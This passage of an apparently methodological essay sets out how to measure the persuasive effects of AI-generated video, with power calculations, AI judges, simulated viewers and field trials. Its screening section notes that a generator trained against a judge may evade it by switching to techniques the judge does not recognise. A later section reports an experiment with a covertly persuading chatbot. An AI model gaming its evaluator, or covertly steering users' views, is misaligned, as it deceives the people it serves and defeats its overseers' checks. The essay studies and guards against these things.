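Lakens calculates that ruling out effects beyond 0.1 in either direction takes 1,713 people per group, and ruling out effects beyond 0.2 takes 429. These figures assume no earlier rating and a true effect of exactly zero, but films made to persuade are unlikely to have zero effect. If the true effect is 0.05 and the limit is 0.1, even the one-sided test needs about 4,940 viewers per group, or 1,780 with an earlier rating. These numbers don't allow for differences between films. If effects vary by 0.1 between films, 20 films are too few to give enough precision, but 100 films with about 2,360 viewers per group are enough.

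Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis for a limit could use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. A release test shouldn't do this, because a developer who recruited only 100 people per group would get a limit of about 0.41, or ten points of support.

### What a small headset study can detect

Researchers with a fixed number of participants can also run the sample-size calculation backwards to find the smallest effect they are likely to detect, as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out. The 85 headset studies that Canet and Marin-Garcia combined had an average of 138 participants. A study that splits 138 people into two groups of 69 and takes no earlier rating has 80% power only for effects of about 0.48 standard deviations or more.

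A study of this size would detect the pooled effect on attitudes (0.38) about 61% of the time and the pooled effect on helping behaviour (0.14) about 13% of the time. An estimated effect would have to be at least about 0.33 to be significant, so any significant result for helping would be more than twice the pooled estimate. If journals prefer significant results, the published studies will exaggerate the effect in the same way that a pilot exaggerates the effect of its winning film.

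These figures are a rough guide, because some studies were much larger than average and others took ratings before and after exposure. But *Virtual reality check*, a review of 1,122 statistical tests from 61 articles published between 2002 and 2018, also found weaknesses in statistical power and reporting.

Small studies are still appearing. *Beyond the TV* (2026) describes an experiment with 75 students in five groups of 15. A simple comparison of two such groups can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation. The paper includes a sensitivity analysis showing which effects its sample could detect, as any small study should. A moderate sample would be enough to test a headset version of the nurse's story. Detecting a headset advantage of 0.28 standard deviations, the pooled estimate against 360-degree video on a screen, would take 200 people per group, or about 72 if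 the analysis adjusted for an earlier rating that correlated with the final one at r = 0.8.

### Subgroups and uneven effects

The average may hide a large effect on some viewers. Drivers, for example, might respond more strongly to the film about the nurse than non-drivers do. To find out, the testers have to compare the effects in the two groups directly. A significant effect in only one group doesn't show that the effects differ. If the film moved drivers by three points and non-drivers by two, each with a standard error of 1.2, only the first effect would be significant, but the one-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

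Comparing subgroups takes many more people than measuring the overall effect. If half the viewers are drivers, the difference between the effects on drivers and non-drivers has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many viewers, and detecting one half that size takes 16 times as many. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. With ten separate tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. The testers should name a few subgroups in advance and recruit extra people from any small group they are especially worried about, such as first-time voters.

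Some effects vary between viewers in ways that don't follow any trait the testers recorded. Nobody can observe how the same person would have answered without the film, but the spread of the ratings can hint at such variation. If everyone moved by five points, the standard deviation would stay at 25. If a random one in ten moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move, it would rise to about 29. With 1,000 viewers per group, the testers would easily detect that increase.

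### Dropout

Some participants will leave before the final rating, so the testers need to recruit more than the formula gives. They can calculate how many by dividing the required sample by the share they expect to stay. *Effect of counselling during pulmonary rehabilitation on self-determined motivation towards physical activity*, the plan for a trial with lung patients, gets this slightly wrong. The trial needed 22 people per group, and the plan was to recruit 28 because a quarter were expected to leave, but losing a quarter of 28 leaves 21. Dividing 22 by 0.75 and rounding up gives 30.

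Recruiting extra people doesn't help if those who leave, like the drivers who felt sick in the headset, differ from those who stay. Suppose everyone finishes the gardening film, but 8% of viewers leave during the film supporting the charge, and they would have rated the charge 25 points lower than those who stay. The average among the remaining viewers would then be two points too high, almost as much as a true effect of 0.1. If some of the people who leave won't give a final rating, the testers should report how many left each group and how they had rated the charge at the start, and recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers.

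### Fixing the plan and reporting the result

The testers could still choose among many analyses after seeing which one gives the answer they want. *Preregistration* limits this by putting a dated plan on a public register before data collection starts. The plan names the main measure and comparisons, how the testers will draw films, the sample size, the effect of concern, the subgroups, and the rules for excluding people. It also states when data collection will end. If the testers instead checked the results at five evenly spaced points and stopped at the first significant one, the risk of a false alarm would rise from 5% to about 14%.

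The effect of concern is the most important entry in the plan because the developer, unusually, has a reason to want a null result. If the upper limit came out at 3.5 points, the developer could turn a failure into a pass by raising the effect of concern from 2.5 to 4 points.

The table uses invented figures to show how the testers might report their results. Each main group has 2,000 viewers, the 40 films are drawn at random, and the effect of concern is 2.5 points. The last two rows use smaller samples.

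| Comparison | Difference in points | 90% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated film against unrelated film | 7.0 | 6.0 to 8.0 | Above the effect of concern |
| Generated film against script | 2.5 | 1.6 to 3.4 | Above zero; may exceed the effect of concern |
| Unlabelled film against labelled film | 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Above zero but below the effect of concern |
| Generated film against human-made film | −0.5 | −1.7 to 0.7 | No clear difference; a gap of 2.5 points ruled out |
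| Generated film against script, viewers over 65 | 1.5 | −1.0 to 4.0 | Undetermined |
| Best pilot film against unrelated film, new viewers | 10.6 | 9.5 to 11.7 | Above the effect of concern; the pilot estimate was 13.0 |

The test included too few viewers over 65 to rule out either a large effect of picture and sound on older people or no effect at all. The testers would need to recruit more older viewers to estimate the effect more precisely.

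The report should also show the result for each film. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* recommends plotting test materials one by one, because averaging across them makes flaws hard to notice. With 50 viewers per film, chance alone would typically put about nine points between the highest and lowest of 40 equally persuasive films. If three films stood far outside that range and all three showed the ambulance stuck in traffic, the testers could make new versions without the ambulance and test whether the effect disappeared.

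## Screening with automated judges and simulated viewers

A developer can't run a trial like the one for the congestion charge on everything its generator makes. If it wanted to check 200 prompts in ten languages after each of five model updates a year, it would have to test 10,000 films, even with only one film per combination. At 565 viewers per film, the trials would need more than five million people.

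Software could do part of this work. An AI judge can rate the films, and a simulated viewer, an AI model prompted to act as an audience member, can answer the attitude questions. A response-prediction model can estimate the audience's reaction from people's reactions to earlier material. These tools can help testers decide which films to show people, but none has yet predicted the attitude shifts caused by similar videos well enough to replace a human trial.

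### AI judges

An AI judge takes in a film's pictures and sound and scores them against a written guide. For the congestion-charge films, the testers would work in this order:

1. Define each manipulative technique, with examples from pictures and music as well as speech.
2. Have the judge mark every moment at which a technique occurs and explain why.
3. Have trained people label a random few hundred of the same films without seeing the judge's marks.
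4. Compare the two sets of labels, separately for each technique and language.

The resulting score measures propensity, which doesn't reliably predict how far a film shifts attitudes, so testers may also ask the judge how persuasive each film is.

*CogenPVG* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human verdicts on persuasive videos. In its system, AI agents write, illustrate and edit a video while other agents criticise each draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the system's videos with those from five other systems, and 36 people made 720 similar comparisons. Both Gemini and the people favoured the new system over every rival, but Gemini did so by wider margins. Against a system that assembles stock footage, Gemini chose the new system about nine times out of ten, and people chose it about seven times out of ten.

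The judge was much less useful for finer distinctions. Xiao and colleagues removed some or all of the critics from their system and had both the judge and people rate the persuasiveness of the results from 1 to 5.

| Version of the system | AI judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| All critics | 4.80 | 3.76 |
| No critics | 4.67 | 3.57 |
| No critic of the arguments | 4.75 | 3.42 |
| No critics of storyboard, pictures, sound or editing | 4.68 | 3.17 |

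The automated judge gave every version nearly full marks. It ranked the version without critics last, but people ranked it second. It also rated the full system's videos the least memorable of the four, whereas people rated them the most memorable. Even the human ratings are only opinions about persuasiveness and don't measure attitude shifts.

### Simulated viewers

To simulate a trial, the testers give a model the profile of a possible participant, such as a 52-year-old nurse who drives to work. They show it either the congestion-charge film or the gardening film and ask it the survey questions. After repeating this with thousands of profiles, they subtract one group's average from the other's, as they would with people.

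The best results so far come from text. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, described a study in *Nature*, led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, that tested whether language models can predict the results of social science experiments. GPT-4 simulated the answers to 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. Its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. However, they were systematically too large.

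Reactions to video are harder to simulate. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 673 Americans each watch two of 120 short Instagram videos and rate how arousing, dramatic and novel they were. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni predicted each person's ratings from the same videos and that person's profile. On a scale where 1 means identical ratings, each model's agreement with the matching person was 0.14, compared with 0.29 between two people. Showing the models three examples of human answers raised agreement to 0.23 for Gemini and 0.19 for Qwen. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help.

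Screening needs the average reaction to a film rather than one person's rating, and averages may be easier to predict. But the participants rated their impressions of the videos, not their attitudes, and no control group watched something else, so the study can't show whether simulated viewers predict attitude shifts. Xiao and colleagues did ask about attitudes, and found that people's agreement with the message rose by an average of 0.60 on a five-point scale after they watched videos from the team's system. When Gemini 2.5 Pro simulated a viewer who began neutral, the simulated viewer's agreement rose by 1.59. The human participants didn't all begin neutral, so the comparison is rough, but the simulated shift looks far too large.

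Testers who try to fix this by choosing the model or prompt with the most lifelike answers can make matters worse, as Li and Ji (2026) found in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They simulated 59,508 participants in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 ways of changing climate attitudes and behaviour. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as those from simple regressions fitted to human data, but the simulations misjudged the effects by about nine points out of 100, twice the regressions' error.

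Li and Ji then added examples of answers from similar real people to the prompts. Individual answers became more accurate in all three models, but the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases. Claude 3 Haiku's error for climate action rose from 8 points to 44. Asking the models to reason from values to beliefs to behaviour improved the estimated effects in eight of nine cases, but a tester who looked only at realism would have rejected that prompt. The three models were small, and newer models may do better. Testers should still validate a simulation on the difference between groups, because that is the number they will use.

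The simulated answers had the largest errors on questions about actions. Among real participants, belief in climate change barely correlated with climate action (0.11), but the correlation in GPT-4o mini's simulated answers was 0.39. Screening with a simulated audience may therefore fail to flag films that get supporters to sign a petition without changing anyone's opinion.

### Models trained on human responses

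A developer that has run many trials can train a model to predict the result of the next one. The closest published test uses headlines from the website Upworthy, which showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same article. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), a language model trained on these experiments picked the winning headline 46.9% of the time, and a much simpler regression picked it 46.3% of the time. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time with four headlines and half the time with two, so the models had learned something, but they still chose wrongly in most experiments.

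Another approach uses brain recordings instead of past trials. Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts how the brain will respond to a video's images, sound and words, as measured by fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues trained it on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others (*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, 2026). For one group of 176 people, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of a typical member's own scan.

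Predicting brain activity is only useful for screening if the activity predicts what people think or do. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) tested the previous version of the model on 48 YouTube videos. The strength of the predicted response had almost no correlation with which moments viewers replayed (0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15). It didn't predict which videos had the most views or likes either, though all 48 were already popular, which makes differences harder to detect. Sahu and Pandey think a model trained to predict the average brain loses the variation that would have predicted behaviour.

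The results for memory are mixed. *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior* (Rodrigues, 2026) compared TRIBE v2's predicted brain activity with the visual features from which the model computes it. The brain predictions were better at forecasting which clips people would remember in one collection (a correlation of 0.42 against 0.37) and worse in another (0.54 against 0.59). When Rodrigues trained the brain-based forecast on the first collection and tested it on the second, the correlation fell to 0.14. A developer that validates its predictor on advertisements therefore can't assume it will work on police thrillers.

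Brain recordings from real viewers have a better track record. In *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, an EEG measure taken while people watched business pitches correlated at 0.66 with the money the entrepreneurs raised, compared with 0.46 for the viewers' own predictions. The reported p-values imply that the study used only about 14 pitches, so the true EEG correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.9. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, found that forecasts from brain activity held up even when the people scanned were unrepresentative of the market. *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness* extends brain-based prediction to ISIS propaganda videos. But these methods need people in a laboratory, so they can't screen thousands of films.

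### Very different messages and similar films

A model can predict effects well across a varied set of messages and still be poor at ranking films that resemble one another. If its errors are unrelated to the true effects, the correlation between predicted and true effects is

spread of true effects ÷ √(spread of true effects² + typical error²)

If a model's typical error is 0.08 standard deviations, the correlation between its predictions and the actual effects would be 0.93 across very different messages, whose effects might vary by 0.2. Across films whose effects vary by only 0.03, about as much as in the most varied set of campaign advertisements, the correlation would be 0.35, even though the model would be equally accurate. At that correlation, picking the top-scoring film out of 50 would give, on average, only about a third of the advantage of a perfect ranking.

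The choice of test videos can therefore inflate a predictor's score. Dang, He and colleagues (2026) also used TRIBE v2 to predict memorability in *From Seeing to Remembering*. They reported 0.64 on videos from the collection where Rodrigues got 0.42. They sampled videos more evenly from the least to the most memorable, which put more extreme cases in the test. They also used a different statistical model, so the sampling probably explains only part of the gap.

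The survey-experiment study shows a similar pattern. The researchers also tried to predict the results of 15 megastudies, large experiments that typically compare many attempts to change the same outcome. The correlations were lower for these, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Many encouraging results concern only the direction of an effect. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated foreign-policy discussions and matched the direction of the human effect in five of six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulation to choose which treatments to test on people. That is sensible when the direction of a treatment's effect is unknown, as with the police thriller.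 But a film that argues for a congestion charge will nearly always shift viewers towards supporting it, and testers need to know which of 10,000 such films shifts them most.

### How a screen can mislead

Simulated audiences often vary too little. Qwen's ratings of the Instagram videos had a standard deviation of 0.82, compared with 1.43 for people. The same raw shift would therefore give a standardised effect 74% larger in the simulation. A simulation with too little variation could also miss a film that strongly affects only a few viewers.

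Simulated people can also be too agreeable. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* cites work in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy. In one analysis of the Upworthy data, raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the human effect, while in another study simulated readers overstated the effect of rewriting headlines. Because the errors run in both directions, no single correction will fix them.

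A model may also recall a published result instead of predicting it. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate experiments published in 2022, including a version of a famous problem about lives saved or lost in an epidemic, so the results may have been in its training data. Recall can't explain all of the accuracy, because GPT-4's predictions in the survey-experiment study were also accurate for results that were not posted until after its training data ended. Testers can rule out recall by validating the screen on their own unpublished trials.

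Predictions can be accurate for a whole population but wrong about particular groups. Both models in the Instagram study predicted that younger people would find the videos more stimulating, though actual viewers didn't differ significantly by age. Both also understated a real difference between women and men. In the climate simulations, countries whose answers were simulated realistically were hardly more likely to have their effects predicted accurately (a correlation of 0.10). Chen, Hu and Lu found that experiments involving ethnicity and social norms were among the hardest to predict. A screen validated on Americans could therefore fail on films about a minority, or on the same films shown in India.

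If a developer trains its generator to get low scores from the judge, the generator may become less manipulative, or it may switch to techniques the judge doesn't recognise. For instance, it could replace the ominous music in an anti-shelter film with a long silence. The scores would fall in both cases, so the developer should keep a second judge out of training and check with new viewers that the films' effects have fallen too.

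Someone could also use a screen to make films more powerful. Dang and colleagues had a language model rewrite a video prompt over 20 rounds, guided by predicted brain activity, and kept the version with the best combined score for memorability and faithfulness to the original prompt. They report that a user study supported the gain in human memory. A propagandist could use a good predictor of persuasion in the same way, which is a reason to restrict access to the predictor.

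### From 10,000 films to a human trial

The testers can use a screen without trusting it, provided they also show people some of the films it passes:

1. Generate the films, fix the scoring rules, and score every film with the judge and the simulated viewers.
2. Flag the 500 films with the highest scores on either measure.
3. Draw 100 of the flagged films and 200 of the other 9,500 at random.
4. Show each of the 300 films to 100 new viewers, and show a large control group an unrelated film.
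5. Estimate how many strong films the screen missed, and report that number with its uncertainty.

This takes 30,000 viewers plus the control group. If viewers also rate the charge beforehand, each film's estimate has a typical chance error of about 1.5 points. Suppose the testers call a film strong if it shifts support by at least 7.5 points. They should retest any film that appears to reach that threshold on new viewers before counting it as strong, as they would with the winners of a pilot.

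If 30 of the 100 flagged films tested prove strong, but only four of the 200 others do, a flagged film is 15 times as likely to be strong as one the screen passed. At those rates, there are about 150 strong films among the 500 flagged (30%) and 190 among the 9,500 passed (2%), so the screen has missed an estimated 190 of 340 strong films, or 56%. Because the random sample contained only four strong films, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 480. Even if the sample had contained none, the screen could have missed up to about 140. If the testers had tested only the flagged films, they could not have estimated how many strong films the screen missed.

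The same trial can correct the screen's estimate of the generator's average effect:

average effect = average prediction for all films + average of (measured effect − predicted effect) in the human trial

The testers weight the flagged films at 5% and the others at 95%, their shares of the 10,000. If the simulated viewers predict an average shift of nine points, and the measured effects are on average five points lower than predicted, the corrected estimate is four points. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* also studies using model predictions alongside human data rather than in its place. How much the predictions reduce the number of films needed depends on how well they track the measured effects. In a simple random sample, the best weighting of the predictions would cut that number by up to 64% with a correlation of 0.8, but by only 9% with a correlation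 of 0.3.

Each model update can change the kinds of films the generator makes, so an old miss rate may no longer apply. After every major update, the testers should show people a fresh random sample of its films and add the results to the data they use to validate the screen.

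## Estimating effects outside the laboratory

The 30,000 people in that trial would watch a film about the congestion charge because the testers paid them to. At home, many would scroll past it, half-watch it while cooking, or see a film from the other side an hour later. For these people, a paid viewing overstates the film's effect. It can also understate a generator's effect over time, because someone might watch its films every evening for months, get versions that mention their own street, or grow fond of a recurring character.

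*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Laboratory tests measure only acceptance. To see how hard it is to get people to receive a message, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a persuasive chatbot. The advertisements reached 8,253 users and produced 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages.

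### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The most thorough test of both steps is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get used to it. Software then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight more weeks:

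- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. Participants earned $4 for every week they held at least ten conversations, on any subject. The table compares the two kinds of persuasion, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

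| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in the share taking the chatbot's side, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The gap arose mainly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs and money. Other political subjects would have offered fewer openings. Abortion, for example,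 came up in 0.04% of conversations.

The rarity of these arguments only partly explains the small effect. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by 0.51 estimates the effect on people who received an argument because of the instruction, assuming the instruction didn't change anyone else's views. That estimate is about 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The researchers suggest that a passing mention is much weaker than a long conversation full of information.

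Timing probably widened the gap too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, whereas some participants had last seen a covert argument weeks before the survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14. Participants' own behaviour determined who was in this group, so the estimate is only suggestive. But an earlier pilot on the same service also suggests that effects fade. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 by the final survey, about nine weeks after the chatbot had stopped. Nobody followed up the open conversation about basic income, so its lasting effect may be much closer to the covert one than the measured effects of 21 points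 and 1 point suggest.

A company could try harder than the researchers did by raising its subject more often or training the model to persuade. But it would risk losing users, because even the researchers' restrained version made people rate the chatbot as more biased and less worth using in future, each by about 0.12 standard deviations.

### From a chatbot to a video feed

Testers of video also have to measure how often the message reaches people, but the low figure for the chatbot may not apply. A chatbot with a hidden goal has to wait for its user to mention money or work. A feed selects the next clip, so it can show an entire film about the congestion charge to someone who has never thought about it. A generated police thriller could include the message in its plot. But viewers can swipe away after a second, whereas people who ask a chatbot a question usually want the answer.

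Experiments show that existing social media feeds can shift opinion without a conversation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that paid American users of the social network X to spend seven weeks on either a feed selected by X's algorithm or a feed of posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Among people who had previously used the newest-first feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, more than three times the covert chatbot's effect. The feed contained ordinary posts on many subjects, so the figure can't predict the effect of generated video.

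Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow after it was switched off. Removing an influence therefore doesn't always reveal the effect it has already had. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 American election. They detected no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates, but those users could likewise have seen many advertisements before the study began. Most of the presidential advertisements also targeted the party's own supporters, whose opinions had little room to shift further in its favour.

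### Personalised video and the limits of clicks

A generator can make a different video for each viewer. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, tested this with an Indian company that sells eco-friendly products. They randomly assigned 21,328 of its customers to receive one of three advertisements by WhatsApp: a personalised AI-generated video, a personalised picture with text, or a video that was the same for everyone. In the personalised video, a digital copy of the brand's ambassador delivered a message based on the customer's purchase history. A customer who had bought dishwashing liquid, for example, might hear her own name and an invitation to try a new cleaning product. The company's marketing team controlled the wording, and the AI matched the ambassador's voice and face to it.

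The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025) found that personalised videos raised the share of people who clicked by 9.4 percentage points compared with pictures and 6.5 points compared with a generic video. The researchers estimate that 10,000 such videos would cost about $13 each, compared with $120 for filming a celebrity.

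A click shows that someone noticed the advertisement and wanted to see more, but not whether they liked the company better afterwards, bought anything, or remembered the message a week later. Everyone in the experiment got an advertisement, so the results can't show the total effect of getting one. Each customer saw only one, and part of the appeal may have been the surprise of being greeted by name in a video, which would wear off as such videos became common.

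Political clips can attract attention without changing attitudes. *A policy-focused TikTok improved opinions of Kamala Harris* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which about 1,200 Americans watched one of four Harris campaign videos or a clip of teenagers dancing. All four campaign videos made people more willing to share what they had seen, but only the one about policy improved the average opinion of Harris.

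Personalisation may likewise do more to get a message noticed than to make it convincing. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) cites a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain in which tailoring a chatbot's answers to each person's attitudes and background added little to its persuasive effect. The congestion-charge testers could check whether this holds for video by naming the viewer's neighbourhood in a random half of the films, then measuring how many people kept watching and how much support for the charge changed.

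### A rough forecast

A simple formula turns a laboratory result into a forecast for a whole city:

average lasting shift = effect of one attentive viewing × reach × attention × retention

Reach is the share of adults whose screens show the film. Attention is the share of the laboratory effect that remains when people watch as they normally would, and retention is the share of that effect still present a month later. The numbers in the table are invented, except for the seven-point figure and its range, which come from the example results for the generated films.

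| Term | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one attentive viewing, in points | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Reach | 2% | 10% | 50% | 25 |
| Attention | 3% | 15% | 75% | 25 |
| Retention | 10% | 30% | 90% | 9 |

Multiplying the middle values (7 × 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.30) gives an effect of about 0.03 points on the 100-point scale. If each range is 90% likely to contain the true value and the errors are unrelated, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.4 points. Knowing the exact effect of an attentive viewing would barely narrow that range, so a developer that wants a better forecast should spend any further money on estimating the other three terms.

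Expert estimates of how much of an effect would persist outside the laboratory vary widely. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but individual answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

Estimates of retention vary even within one study. The same researchers showed people a three-minute video of a teacher who supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Five weeks later, 56% of the video's effect on an attitude scale remained. On the single question about tuition, the increase in the share in favour fell from about 13 percentage points to about five. Stories and AI conversations also lose much of their effect over time, though at different rates.

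Reach varies more than any other factor. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Reach also depends on how much a campaign is willing to spend, which testers can't predict from an experiment. They should therefore report separate results for different scenarios, such as a local campaign with a small budget and a film that half the city sees.

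Multiplying averages also assumes that people who watch the film respond as non-viewers would. If drivers watch the film against the charge to the end and cyclists skip it, the film may mostly reach people who already agree with it. The formula covers only one film. Watching 50 won't necessarily change someone's attitude 50 times as much, and opposing films may cancel part of the effect.

### Choice and a simulated feed

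Testers can study the role of choice by first asking participants whether they would rather watch a film for the charge, a film against it, or one about gardening. Software then lets a random half watch what they like and gives everyone else a film at random. Among the people who got a random film, testers can compare its effect on those who wanted to watch it with its effect on those who would have avoided it. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with news articles about legalising marijuana.

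A simulated feed comes closer to ordinary viewing. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a website that resembled YouTube, where researchers changed which videos were recommended. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania. Slanted recommendations had little effect on opinions, though a small effect remains possible. In an earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledged practical limits on the effects that such experiments can detect.

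For the congestion charge, the testers could build a feed of 50 short clips that participants are free to skip. A random third of participants would get two films supporting the charge in their feed, another third would get one film on each side, and the rest would get only unrelated clips. If 40% of the first group watch the two films and the whole group's average support rises by two points, dividing the rise by the share who watched, as Velez and colleagues did, gives an effect of about five points on those who watched. The feed would let the testers measure attention instead of inventing a value for it.

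### Repeated viewing over weeks

It is hard to measure whether effects build up with repeated exposure. Baum and colleagues showed some people one partisan article and others two, a week apart. There were nine combinations of articles, each shown to at most 148 people. The results were so imprecise that the effect of two Fox News articles could have been anything from almost six times the effect of one to a large effect in the opposite direction. They concluded that settling the question would require an unrealistic number of participants.

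A developer can make the problem easier by comparing one film with twelve instead of two. The films should all be different, since a generator's users would rarely watch the same one every week. If the eleven extra films added 0.1 standard deviations, and ratings months apart correlated at 0.5, about 1,180 people per group would be enough. Testers should plan for heavy dropout, because only 54% of participants in the video experiment by Baum and colleagues returned after a week.

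The average effect could hide shifts in opposite directions. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Repetition increased support for action among people who viewed scientific authority favourably and reduced it among those who didn't. Drivers who already oppose the charge might similarly tire of films supporting it, so they should be one of the preregistered subgroups.

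A study of this length can also test whether attachment to a recurring character makes people easier to persuade. A random half of the viewers would see the same nurse each week, and the rest would hear the same arguments from a new presenter each time. If attachment matters, the gap between the groups should grow over the weeks. The only hint of this in the chatbot experiment is that covert persuasion had a larger estimated effect on people who trusted the service beforehand (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), and that difference could easily be chance.

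Both groups should rate the charge immediately after the last film and again a month later. The later rating replaces the guess about retention, if researchers can delay the debriefing that long.

### A staged release as an experiment

The most realistic test takes place during the release. The developer randomly selects which consenting applicants get access to the generator first. The others wait, and both groups answer the same surveys. Because the early users decide whether and what to watch, the difference between the groups' answers includes the effects of choice, distraction, repetition and opposing messages.

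The developer has to randomly assign people before any of them first use the product. As the experiment on X shows, withdrawing a product from existing users can miss effects that have already taken hold. The developer also has to keep the waiting group from using the product long enough to measure effects that build up over time, which may hurt its business.

These studies need large samples when few people use the generator in the way that shifts attitudes. If it shifts an attitude by 0.1 standard deviations among people who watch a certain kind of film, but only one early user in five watches that kind, the average difference between the groups is 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that difference takes about 29,400 people per group if ratings correlate at 0.5. A company with millions of subscribers could find that many, but getting them to answer surveys is harder. Velez and colleagues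 invited 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423.

Delaying access for some accounts works for entertainment that people watch alone, but not for propaganda, because people on the waiting list can see clips that early users have made and shared. The developer could instead open the generator in some randomly chosen cities before others and survey residents, including those who don't use it. Clips will still cross city boundaries, which makes the measured effect too small, and the number of cities limits the precision of the estimate, much as the number of films does in a laboratory test.

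Outsiders need to be able to check the result. Platforms routinely run large experiments but, as Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, usually don't disclose them. Besides preregistering its plan, a developer could give independent researchers access to the data. Researchers can also run some experiments without a company's permission on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds. They could randomly vary how many generated clips appear in a feed that volunteers have agreed to use, and survey the volunteers for months.

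## Deciding whether and how to release

Before a developer can experiment on early users, someone has to decide that the generator is safe enough for them, and the trial results alone don't show whether it is. In the invented results for the congestion charge, the generated films shift support by seven points, about as much as films made by professionals. One reader could take that as a reason to hold the generator back, and another as proof that it adds nothing new. So the testers should agree in advance how large an effect would worry them, what they will compare it with, and how they will respond to each possible result.

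### Setting the effect of concern

The 2.5-point effect of concern in the earlier results was only an example. A developer can derive a limit by working backwards from a harm. Suppose the city will soon hold a close vote on the charge, and the developer doesn't want any single film to shift the average opinion of all residents by one point. Rearranging the forecast formula gives

effect of concern = harmful shift in the population ÷ (reach × attention × retention)

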